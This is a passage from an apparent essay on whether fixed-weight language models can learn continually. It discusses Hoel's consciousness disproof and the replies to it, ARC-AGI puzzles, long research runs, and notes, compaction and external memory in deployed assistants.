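The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also objects to fixed weights, but in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) he argues that current language models are not conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. He does call them intelligent in the everyday sense, so one could accept his proof and still believe that a fixed-weight model can master a new card game.

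Hoel's proof starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict a system's experience from its inner workings, then compare the prediction with what the system's behaviour suggests. Hoel replaces the system with one that behaves identically but works differently, such as a lookup table that stores a reply to every possible input. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction depends on behaviour alone, the two always match, so no experiment could test the theory, and he calls it trivial. He argues that every theory on which a language model is conscious is either false or trivial in this sense, because the model computes a fixed function that a lookup table could copy.

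*Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* (Hoel) exempts people from its argument because they learn continually, and a fixed table cannot stand in for something that changes with experience. The proof therefore requires that in-context learning not count as continual learning. Hoel argues that it doesn't count because a chatbot receives the whole conversation again with every message, and the same message with the same history always produces the same probabilities. He contrasts this with a person, who has to learn from a conversation as it goes along to make a sensible next remark.

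Whether a deployed model is static depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Hoel defines a static system as one that always gives the same output for the same input, setting aside randomness and internal changes that the inputs did not cause. If the system is the weights plus the key-value cache, it receives one token at a time. When it first receives "trastin", it cannot predict what comes next. Later it receives "trastin green", and the next time "trastin" arrives, it predicts "green". The same input has produced different outputs because earlier inputs changed the system, so it is not static by Hoel's definition. An essay on the site Participatory Mind makes a similar point about the cache.

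Hoel's redescription of chatbots would also work on many systems that plainly learn. The weights of an artificial network trained by gradient descent depend only on its starting point and the examples it has seen, so its answer to a new question is a fixed function of the question and its history. Hoel would say that replacing the network with that function isn't fair, because supplying the history changes what counts as the input, but the same reply applies to a language model with a cache. He also suggests that the learning that matters may be impossible to separate from the physical system doing it, with no stored memory to read or write. That standard would exclude chatbots, but also any digital network whose weights keep changing, because a computer reads and writes those weights too.

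According to The Unfinishable Map's *Hoel's Disproof of LLM Consciousness*, Michael Cerullo made the central objection in a 2026 reply, which is that Hoel has no principled way to distinguish a history stored in weights from one stored in a context. The site, which is committed to a non-physical view of the mind, answers on Hoel's behalf that the same machinery processes token 1 and token 10,000. The weights are the same for both tokens, but the cache that the machinery reads is not.

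Other replies do not address in-context learning. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* argues that the proof assumes two positions are false. One is that consciousness is nothing beyond its causal role, as temperature is whatever makes mercury expand. The other is that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Hoel responded that both positions are extreme and that either would also imply that language models are not conscious. In a later post, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, the same blogger objects to inferring that a system is not conscious from the fact that no falsifiable theory calls it conscious. There is also no falsifiable theory of which systems compute, but nobody concludes from this that computers don't compute.

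*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (2026) objects that nobody could ever build the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Hoel's argument requires only that the table exist in principle, so the objection succeeds only if a theory of consciousness may ignore physically impossible systems.

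None of this settles whether language models are conscious. Hoel suggests that models adapt poorly to novelty because they lack consciousness, which he connects to their lack of continual learning. He says his result gives grounds to believe this, but his proof does not establish it. Lack of consciousness also cannot explain why some fixed-weight systems adapt better than others, since on his account none of them is conscious.

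### New puzzles and runs that last for days

Tests that use new problems are better evidence about flexibility than definitions are. The best known is the ARC-AGI series, in which each puzzle has its own rule. In the original format, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. A later version uses small interactive games without instructions. Interconnects attributed rapid progress on ARC-AGI in 2025 to reasoning models, which make better use of what is in their context.

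Such a puzzle measures how well a solver handles a new task, and the interactive games also require a player to revise its ideas as it acts. Neither requires the solver to remember anything a month later. A high score is evidence of learning through activity only if the weights stayed fixed. The rules of a test have to ensure this, because some systems take gradient steps on each puzzle's examples. Even with fixed weights, a solver that writes and runs programs to check its guesses is using more than its own activations.

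Suppose that a system built on a language model finds the first proof of an open conjecture on the third day of a research run. Training could not have stored the proof in the weights, since the proof did not yet exist. If the weights stayed fixed for those three days, the run would refute the simple form of the sceptic's argument as thoroughly as any single result could. But the length of the run wouldn't show that the weights stayed fixed, because three days is long enough to retrain a model on its own attempts. Outsiders cannot compare the weights before and after if the developer keeps the model private.

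Sutton would probably be unimpressed either way. When Patel raised the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known assumptions, which resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the empirical world by seeing what happens. Proofs also suit a fixed-weight system because a computer can check them. The system can try an idea, find out that it fails and try another, keeping a record of the failures in a file. An editor learning an employer's taste gets much less feedback and has to wait much longer for it.

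### Notes, files and tools

A deployed assistant usually combines a model with software that can save notes, search old conversations, open files and run programs. *LiveMem* (2026) explains that such systems need this software because, while the weights are fixed, anything that leaves the context window stops affecting the output unless another system has stored it and puts it back. The paper calls this process reconstructive inference because the model rebuilds its working state by reading a description of what happened.

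Long tasks usually rely on compaction. As the context window fills up, the model writes a summary, and a new context begins with the summary in place of the original text. If 200,000 tokens become 2,000, the model has to drop 99% of the text, and it must choose what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the task will require. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that notes for future sessions serve the same purpose as these summaries, and expects the combination to become quite useful as models improve. It also reports that models differ in how well they use notes. Kimi K2.5 treated whatever was at the start of its context as important and kept mentioning an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignored.

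More notes are therefore not always better. *Continual Learning in Transition* warns that a memory system that only adds material eventually accumulates noise, so research has to cover what to remove as well as what to store. The paper also counts the key-value cache as external memory, alongside databases, just as Hoel treats the context as external to the model. Whether a store is called external matters less than how long it lasts and what writes to it. Training changes the weights, each new token adds to the cache, and a program writes files that remain after the cache is gone.

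When an assistant reads its notes at the start of a session, it turns them into keys and values, and its use of them during that session is learning through activity. Between sessions, the notes are stored on disk. If an assistant improves over a month this way, that is evidence that fixed weights plus external memory can support lasting improvement, but not that activity alone can. We can infer little from this about a mouse's cortex, because mice don't store notes outside their brains.

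A controlled experiment could separate the contributions of the different kinds of storage. After a system has worked at a job for a month, the tester could remove one kind at a time and check whether performance returns to its starting level.

| What the tester does | What a return to the starting level would show |
|---|---|
| Opens a new context and keeps the notes, files and current weights | The improvement depended on the earlier context |
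| Deletes the notes and files and keeps the context open | It depended on external memory |
| Restores the original weights and keeps everything else | It depended on weight change |

Ordinary deployment does none of this. A provider can replace the model during the month, and a product can retrieve old conversations without notifying the user. Productivity figures combine all of these sources. Patel cited a study of experienced developers in code repositories they knew well, who felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei estimated in the same interview that coding models were making work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Even if both figures are right for their time and place, neither is evidence of whether a model learned anything, or where.

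The person using the system changes too. After six months with an assistant, an employer knows which instructions work, has written a guide to the house style and no longer asks for things the assistant does badly. The results improve partly because of learning that took place in the employer's synapses.
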